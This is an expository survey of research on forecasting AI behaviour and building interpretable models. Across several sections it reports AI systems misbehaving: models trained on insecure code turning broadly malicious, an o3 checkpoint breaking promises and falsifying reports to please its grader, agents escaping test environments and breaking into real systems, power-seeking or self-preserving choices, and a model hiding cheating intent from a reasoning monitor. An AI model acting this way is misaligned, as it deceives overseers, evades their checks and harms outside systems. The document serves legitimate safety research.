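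Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to improve forecasts by rating what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, from 0 to "5 or more", for things such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, and how unusual the question is. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess. They then used a language model to apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

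A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose there were only four scales, and a model's abilities on them were 1, 2, 4 and 2. It would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand is 4 and the model's second ability is only 2. This comparison predicts the failure and roughly explains it, although the explanation is in terms of the model's test record, not its weights.

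For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the 19 ratings to forecast the chance that the language model would answer a question correctly. The score is how often the forecast gave a higher chance to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The forecasts scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data, and 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely.

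The stated probabilities were also off by only about one percentage point on average on familiar tasks, and about four on new benchmarks. A much larger forecaster, a language model that read the full text of each question, did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on a laptop for the simple forecaster.

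The drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this drop to gaps in their data, including a shortage of very hard questions. The best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5. Today's models are far stronger, so the scales would need many more questions at the top to show where these models fail.

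All of this concerns what a model can do, and none of the 18 scales measures whether it will use an ability to help or to deceive its user. Zhou and colleagues suggest that others could add scales for such tendencies.

### Behaviour too rare to see in tests

A company may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. Even if the model passes every test, it could still have a failure rate of one in ten thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from the same tests.

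Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that gets a refusal today may get dangerous instructions on the hundredth attempt. Jones and colleagues therefore measured the probability that each test request would produce the bad behaviour, even if it never actually did. They then asked how the riskiest request gets worse as the number of requests grows. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n exceeds. For large n, they found that

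−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k),

where c and k are constants that they estimated from the ten riskiest test requests.

Suppose the riskiest request in ten has a probability of 10^(−8) of producing the behaviour, the riskiest in a hundred 10^(−4), and the riskiest in a thousand 10^(−2). The exponent halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If this continues, the riskiest request in 10,000 will produce the behaviour one time in ten, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one time in three. The developers can forecast this from a thousand requests, none of which produces the behaviour more than 1% of the time.

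The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. When they used 900 test requests to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more.

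Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test requests instead of extrapolating from the most extreme ones.

A smaller experiment, closer to real use, counted an answer as a success if it contained a key piece of the instructions. In this experiment, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also tested whether any of 100,000 job descriptions would make a model choose options that gained it power or kept it running. In the cases that matter most, where no tested description had made the model more than 50% likely to choose such an option, the forecast probabilities were off by 14 percentage points on average.

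No forecast reached further than about a thousand times the number of tests, because the researchers had to run the larger set to find the true answer. They expect the same trend to extend to billions of requests, but nobody has checked. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. This is the same distribution shift that limits ordinary testing. ARC's mechanistic estimates are meant to avoid sampling, but they don't yet work on trained language models.

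### Narrow training with broad effects

The forecasts discussed so far are for a fixed model. Developers also need to predict how further training will change a model, and the results have badly surprised them.

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the security hole. Afterwards the model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, giving harmful advice and writing that AI should enslave people. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were of this kind, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

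In a comparison where the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same code produced almost no bad behaviour elsewhere, so the code alone was not responsible. The model that did behave badly seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage its users.

The team discovered the effect by accident. Before publishing it, they showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This is unusually good evidence that the effect was unexpected, because once people know a result, they tend to remember having expected it.

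OpenAI researchers later traced the behaviour to a pattern of internal activity in such models, which they linked to villainous characters in the training text. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage. In hindsight, "be malicious" may be an easier change for training to make than "be malicious only when writing code". Simplicity bias would then favour the broad change, but nobody had used it to forecast the result.

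Good behaviour can also carry over from training to other situations, though not always from the training one would expect. *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in May 2026, describes experiments on older Claude models. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training it on similar dilemmas, the obvious remedy, improved its score on the test but made no difference in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked much better, and cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

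A developer who looked only at the test would have thought both kinds of training had worked. Only the audits, which differed from the training examples, showed which kind had changed the model more generally.

### Models that try to please the grader

Researchers had argued for years that reinforcement learning would teach models to pursue what the grader rewards, even where this differs from what developers want. This forecast seems to have come true, but it is hard to test because a model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to help will act alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness.

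Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes:

1. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, which stated that the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
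3. They gave both copies the same task and compared whose preference each one followed.

The documents had to say that the two parties wanted different things, because in early trials that mentioned only one party, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. The team also couldn't state the grader's preference in the instructions, because a model may recognise that as a test and pick the answer that will look best.

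They applied the method at several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. At a late stage of training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finished work broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. At an early stage, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

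The same thing happened with trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership and even a fictional European law. Its choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of the others. The shift towards the grader was clear in only two of the four main coding tests. In the other two it was smaller, and for some pairings the evidence pointed slightly the other way. Højmark and colleagues do not know why the results differed.

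The 9% is as worrying as the 87% for forecasting. A developer who tested the late model while it believed that honesty was rewarded would have found it fairly honest, but that result would have been a poor guide to its behaviour once the belief changed.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not refute the result for o3, but it means nobody can assume that reinforcement learning will always produce a reward-seeker.

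### Towards laws of training

To forecast such changes before they happen, researchers need to know what makes a behaviour spread. Several have borrowed from population genetics. Suppose a fraction p of a model's answers show some behaviour, and those answers earn s more reward on average than the rest. In the simplest version of what biologists call the replicator equation, p changes at the rate

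dp/dt = c × s × p(1 − p),

where c depends on the training method. A behaviour that pays spreads slowly while it is rare, then quickly, then slowly again as it takes over. If its odds double every ten steps, a behaviour found in one answer in 10,000 reaches half of all answers after about 130 steps. One found in one answer in a million needs only about 200. So a habit too rare for any ordinary test to catch can become normal within the same training run.

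The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning, and how much the reward favoured it, to forecast what training will do. The starting frequency is informative but not enough, because frequencies can change dramatically. The report forecasts that the reward itself will rise in proportion to how much the model's attempts at the same task differ in score, since there is nothing to select when they all score the same. With a single constant, fitted on one run, the method forecast the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, so they accounted for a little over 60% of the variation.

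In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers could use these measurements to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

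One such argument is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a training run has a million steps, divided equally among 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind of task can be reinforced in at most 1,000 steps, while the strategy of working out what the grader wants and doing it can be reinforced in all million. *Physics of RL* proposes this as a hypothesis and supports it with a toy mathematical model. In the model, enough variety in training makes thinking about reward become dominant, even if it is rare at first. The boundary between the cases where this happens and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

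This prediction is uncomfortable because developers usually add variety to make a model's good behaviour more general. Future training runs could contradict it. If o3's training was more varied than Olmo 3's, that might explain why the two models differed, but nobody has shown that this was the cause.

Chance may limit all such forecasts. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times on the same questions in the same order, each time with one of two prompts that asked it to choose its own reward. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one kind became a party loyalist, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense or declared that their answer deserved full marks. This is an extreme case, because no outside signal corrects a model that sets its own reward, and Zhong calls it a toy project. Still, it shows how a forecaster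 could correctly predict the range of outcomes but be unable to say which one the next run will produce.

### Will failures be random or systematic?

Some people who worry about advanced AI expect it to fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal, perhaps through the learned optimisation described earlier. Others expect failures more like industrial accidents. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind becomes more common as models improve.

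They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has a squared error of 4, but its average answer is right, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

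One study tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This pattern also appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so it can't be explained only by hard questions taking longer. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate.

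Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their mistakes on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks were quicker to learn where to go than to learn to get there reliably.

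Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Critics on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected that the conclusion goes well beyond the evidence.

One objection is that "incoherence" measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.20 is variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.07 is variance. The larger model's incoherence is 70%, compared with 50% for the small one, even though its variance is lower and its bias has fallen from 0.20 to 0.03.

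Random behaviour can also serve a purpose. Ofria's organisms got past his randomised tests by behaving partly at random, which would count as high variance on this measure. An AI system that sabotaged one job in ten at random would also look incoherent.

Hägele and colleagues partly acknowledge a further problem, which is that nearly all their tasks had a clear right answer that training had rewarded. Where the reward itself is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will get better at whatever it was rewarded for. The late version of o3 that broke its promise 87% of the time is an example of a systematic failure.

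The study suggests that forecasters should expect to do worse on long tasks, and should predict how often a model will fail rather than what it will do in a particular attempt. Averaging several attempts may help, since it reduced variance in proportion to their number. But this only works where people can compare the attempts before any of them takes effect, so it can't reverse an action such as deleting a file.

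### Models acting in the world

A forecast about a model can fail because of something outside the model, as several AI companies learned in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. In one case the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

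The testers were right that the models would attack whatever they took to be the target, but misjudged what the attacks could reach. They also had no reliable forecast of what a model would do if it saw signs that its surroundings were real. According to Anthropic, the models discounted those signs and carried on recklessly.

*Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent left a supposedly isolated test in July, used a previously unknown software flaw, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. OpenAI had relaxed some of the usual restrictions to find out how capable the models were. The forecast that the models would stay inside the test depended on their capabilities, which the test was meant to measure.

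Some people think failures like these reflect a general limit. On this view, even a complete understanding of a model would not let anyone predict what it will do in an open environment, because its behaviour depends on what it meets there, which depends partly on what it has already done. Ecologists face the same difficulty. Brian Beckage and colleagues argued in *The limits to prediction in ecological systems* (2011) that nobody can list in advance all the features of an environment that will matter to a species, and that species create new opportunities for one another. An AI agent that writes software, answers email and deals with other agents is in a similar position to these species.

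Such uncertainty grows quickly with the length of a task. Suppose a forecaster understands an agent perfectly and can predict the world's response to each of its actions with 99% accuracy. If events diverge from the forecast after any wrong prediction, the forecaster will get the whole course of a 100-step task right about 37% of the time. For a 1,000-step task, this falls to about 0.004%.

Worden (2026) makes the stronger claim, in *AI and World Models*, that no one can extend the results of tests on a large neural network to any other case. He compares a network with a machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the machine gets 120 problems right, he argues, we have learned only about those 120. This is too pessimistic, because if a tester picks the problems at random, 120 correct answers are good evidence that the machine is right at least 97% of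 the time on problems drawn in the same way. Worden also thinks that nobody can prove a general property of a neural network, but verifiers routinely do this for small ones.

He is more convincing about the social world. An AI system's advice can change what people believe, buy or vote for, and no physical theory covers those effects. Forecasting the harm a model might do therefore requires forecasting both what it will write and how people will respond.

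The argument from open environments doesn't rule out forecasts that leave out the details. Beckage and colleagues point out that ecologists can't predict which tree will fill a gap in a forest, but can roughly forecast the overall mix of species. The prediction that varied training favours reward-seeking is of this kind, because it gives the direction in which a tendency should move but not what any model will do on a given day.

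Engineers can also make prediction easier by restricting where a machine can go. Worden gives the example of a steam locomotive, which is complicated but runs on rails, so its designers don't have to consider what it would do in a street or on a beach. An agent with an internet connection has no comparable restriction. In Anthropic's four cases, a test network with no route to the internet would have kept the attacks from reaching outside systems, whatever the models inferred about their surroundings.

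## Can a search be steered toward systems that are easier to check?

A search keeps whatever scores well, so developers can influence what it returns by changing the score or ruling out some candidates in advance. Programmers who need secure software already restrict themselves to methods that make mistakes easy to find, because proving an arbitrary program safe afterwards is much harder. AI developers could similarly train networks with far fewer connections, search for readable programs instead of weights, or accept a program only if it comes with a proof.

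### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary language model, nearly every unit affects nearly every unit in the next layer, so it is hard to trace any one ability. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code with most of these connections missing:

1. Training starts with an ordinary network.
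2. After each step of gradient descent, the software keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough.
3. The software gradually lowers the number it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up non-zero.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Their software froze as many parts of the model as it could at their average values while keeping the model accurate on the task. The circuits that remained were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention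 head copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

One of these explanations led to a successful prediction. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. After ten tokens, two open brackets average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of, say, 0.15 would distinguish them. But after 20 tokens, two open brackets average only 0.1, so the model should wrongly write one closing bracket. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause this error, both in the full model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

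### Do the small circuits belong to the model?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but some of the circuits did not match what the full model was doing.

Drori looked for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, writing "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet the software found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The circuit for a sensible task, choosing "she" or "he", had about ten nodes. Removing parts of a network is itself a search, and with enough parts to choose from, it can create an ability the network did not have.

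Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. The two people in the examples were always of opposite sex, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's sex, and many did. The full model can't have worked that way, because it was right 81% of the time when both people were of the same sex.

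Drori blames the method of finding circuits and leaves open whether sparse training itself is worthwhile. A researcher who replied to the post proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary looks for the combination of discarded parts that does the most damage when switched back on. A circuit that works only because the discarded parts are all off would fail this test.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. A rule passed if, on new text, switching the weight on only where the rule applied recovered at least three quarters of the weight's effect, and switching it on only where the rule didn't apply recovered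 at most a quarter.

Rules passed reliably for 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training makes a large difference, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no short description. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't fully explain what the weight does.

### The price of sparse weights

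Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered weights of a sparse model don't fit into blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion otherwise. Better software could recover some of the lost speed, but Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ordinary ones.

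They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A survey published a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes this as a challenge.

A sparse model could be useful without replacing the ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between the internal activity of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. They suggest building sparse models with bridges for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a special model is a downside, which his team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

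### Lighter constraints on larger models

Other researchers have worked with larger models by constraining less of the network. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added gates to trained models that can block attention between any two tokens. They then trained the models further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near a target. In a model with 7 billion parameters, only 0.44% of the links between tokens stayed open. The loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, so the typical probability of the right token fell from about 10.5% to 10.1%. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer links. The method leaves the rest of the network as dense as before, so it shows where information travels more clearly than what the model does with it.

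Another option is to limit how many units can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 units in each layer's main block be active for any token. They had a language model describe what activates a unit, then use the description to predict which new examples would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for units in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for chance. The ordinary model needed only an eighth as many of these units. The researchers estimate that lowering the limit from 64 active units to eight requires a model about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same.

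The largest of these projects to be trained from scratch is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Just before the output, this model of 8 billion parameters rewrites its internal state h as a sum of three parts,

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a mixture of about 33,000 concepts with human labels, u is a mixture of concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. The score for each possible next token is a weighted sum of the entries in h, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each part contributed. The concept layer contains 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that making a model interpretable reduces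 its performance only slightly and that this reduction does not grow with scale.

This is the most encouraging result on how much must be given up to make a system easier to check, but it covers only the last stage of the computation. An ordinary transformer still computes which concepts are active. About 88% of the contributions to the scores came through concepts, including unlabelled ones. The developers tried removing ε to force everything through the concepts, but they put it back because the model became much less capable.

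The evidence that the performance penalty stays fixed is also weak. In the smallest models, the concept layer made up as much as 89% of the parameters, which hurt their performance and made the improvement in larger models look faster. The fitted curves even imply that, with unlimited parameters and data, a model would have a lower loss with the concept layer than without it, but the curves are probably unreliable that far out.

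### Searching for programs instead of weights

A search can also look for programs that people can read. AlphaEvolve does this, and mathematicians worked out the method in its hypercube program. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) compared programs with networks on miniature versions of Atari games in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They asked language models to write either a Python program that plays a game or all the weights of a small network that plays it. The models had to write the weights in a single reply, without tools.

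Every model's programs performed better than its networks. In the game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, a program by Claude Opus 5 scored 580 and its networks scored about 31. An earlier study reported about 679 for a carefully tuned network trained in the usual way, although that study may have calculated scores differently. A readable program can therefore come fairly close to a trained network in this game, which needs only a few rules.

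Recognising handwritten digits is different because nobody knows a short list of rules for it. GPT-6 Astra wrote networks for this task by designing detectors for strokes, loops and bars, and these networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and this method is also easy to understand. A network of the same design as GPT-6 Astra's, but trained on 60,000 examples, reached 97%.

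### Converting a network into a program

Goworek and colleagues also tried converting weights into code. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra the weights of a Breakout network that Astra had written, but did not let either model run the network. Within about six minutes, each model wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Both models found that the network predicts where the ball will land and ignores the bricks.

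The conversion was easy because Astra had designed the network as a program. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, whereas ordinary training makes nearly all of them nonzero. When the researchers trained networks on three new games, Astra could work out from the weights where things were on the board, but mostly missed how the games worked. In all 10 runs of a test closer to a safety audit, it picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger or described what the poisoned model would do.

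Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with networks that had been trained in the ordinary way. RASP is a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. Their method has three steps:

1. Rewrite the transformer as a RASP program. The translation is exact if a fixed linear formula can replace the step that rescales the numbers in each layer. The full program would be exponentially larger than the network.
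2. Remove every part that makes little difference to the output.
3. Where possible, replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations, such as "find the same symbol" or "look one place back".

The researchers counted a program as faithful if it matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs. When a small transformer could handle inputs longer than those it was trained on, they could often recover a short program from it. One such program finds the most common symbol by counting. The method failed on transformers that could not handle longer inputs, perhaps because their mechanisms were more tangled.

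A 90% match is too low for verification, since a proof about the program would not cover the inputs on which the network differs from it. A developer could avoid this problem by using the program instead of the network. Training would then be a way to find the program, but the developer would lose whatever the network did better.

### Accepting only programs with proofs

The strictest constraint is to reject any program that lacks a machine-checked proof. A person writes a specification, and a language model writes a program and hints for the proof. A checker either accepts the result or returns error messages, in which case the model tries again.

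Suppose the program must find the largest number in a list. It reads through the list and keeps the largest number so far. The hint is that the kept number is always one of those already read, and that none of them is larger. The checker confirms that this is true after the first number and stays true at each step, so it must be true at the end.

In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues published a test of this approach on 12,504 specifications. Language models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver fills in most of the proof, 44% in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean, where proofs usually have to spell out more. The problems differed between languages, so these rates don't directly compare the languages. On the easier task of adding hints to finished Dafny programs, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about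 a year.

Results were much worse when models also had to write the specification. On Verina, a set of 189 Lean problems from the same year, the best model's specifications were right about half the time, and it completed fewer than 5% of the proofs in one attempt. In another 2025 test, CLEVER, models had to write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden correct one, and then write a program and prove that it met the specification. They completed all of these steps for only one of the 161 problems.

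Weak specifications are the hardest failures to catch, such as a sorting specification that a program can satisfy by returning an empty list. A model can also cheat by telling the checker to assume a difficult step instead of proving it, but software can easily detect that.

By 2026 AI systems could write proofs about whole pieces of real software, such as the code behind Signal, though these projects are not directly comparable with the benchmarks. A search that requires proofs still has no exact statement to prove for tasks without an exact specification, such as recognising digits.

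### Does being understandable have to cost power?

Wolfram thinks that requiring a machine learning system to be understandable limits what it can do. As Cheng summarises his view, such a system can't use the power of computationally irreducible processes. Wolfram also believes that training depends on irreducibility. He argues that the space of possible computations is so varied that small random changes keep leading to improvements, so training doesn't get stuck.

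His own experiments only partly support this claim. For the pattern that had to last exactly 50 steps, a simple and perfect solution exists, but his search usually misses it. Here the constraint would make the search harder without making the result worse. He also trained a network in which each unit had at most two inputs. It computed the same function as an ordinary network and used about the same number of connections, but he still could not understand it.

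Gao and colleagues measured the extra computation required. If the computation available to leading developers grew fourfold every year, a model that needed 100 times as much would arrive a little over three years late, and one that needed 1,000 times as much would arrive about five years late. Such a delay would be a serious disadvantage in a commercial race, but it would not make the model impossible to build. It is unknown whether the same multiple would apply to much larger models.

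Cheng's stronger claim is that the valuable abilities are exactly the ones nobody can explain. He cites the failure of expert systems and an ancient Chinese story about a butcher whose every movement depends on the angle of his wrist, the sharpness of the blade and the gap between the bones. Cheng argues that no number of rules can capture such skills, because all these factors affect one another at once. But equations can describe quantities that all depend on one another, as the equations for the orbits of planets do.

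The measurements are also evidence against the idea that what is valuable is exactly what can't be explained. In the sparse models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied, short rules were most common for the weights that mattered most to the model's predictions. About a quarter of those weights had one. The digit results fit Cheng's view better, because the easily understood method makes more than five times as many errors as the trained network, though it still gets most of the digits right.

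The methods so far suggest a weaker trade-off. Constraints that need little extra compute, such as Steerling's concept layer, leave most of the model's computation unexplained, while sparsity, the one constraint that makes whole circuits readable, needs far more. This may change, because researchers have put much less effort into making sparse models efficient than they have for ordinary models.

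### Models that only look understandable

Rewarding a model for being understandable could teach it to look understandable without being so. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an example in March 2025. They penalised a model whenever its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer showed the intention.

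A fixed constraint is harder for a search to exploit than a score. A weight fixed at zero carries no information, whatever else the model learns, and a proof checker applies the same rules however tidy a program looks. But a constraint guarantees only the property it specifies. Gao and colleagues found that their models still spread some concepts over several units that also had other functions.

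Developers can also keep some measures out of training and use them only as tests. Guide Labs scored how well the words promoted by each labelled concept in Steerling-8B fit its label. Training did not reward this score directly, and a language model judge gave an average of 3.8 out of 5. This is better evidence than a score the model was trained to raise, but it would lose its value if developers kept adjusting the training until the score improved.

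The measuring tools need testing too. Korznikov and colleagues compared two common tools for recovering the units a model uses, and tested them on their story model because they knew its true units. The tool that imitates a whole block of the network came much closer to recovering them than the one that only reconstructs the block's output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that a related tool failed on a small artificial model. The tool reproduced the model's behaviour but represented a computation with several successive steps as a sum of single-step ones. The researchers could recognise the mistake because they knew the model's true circuit.
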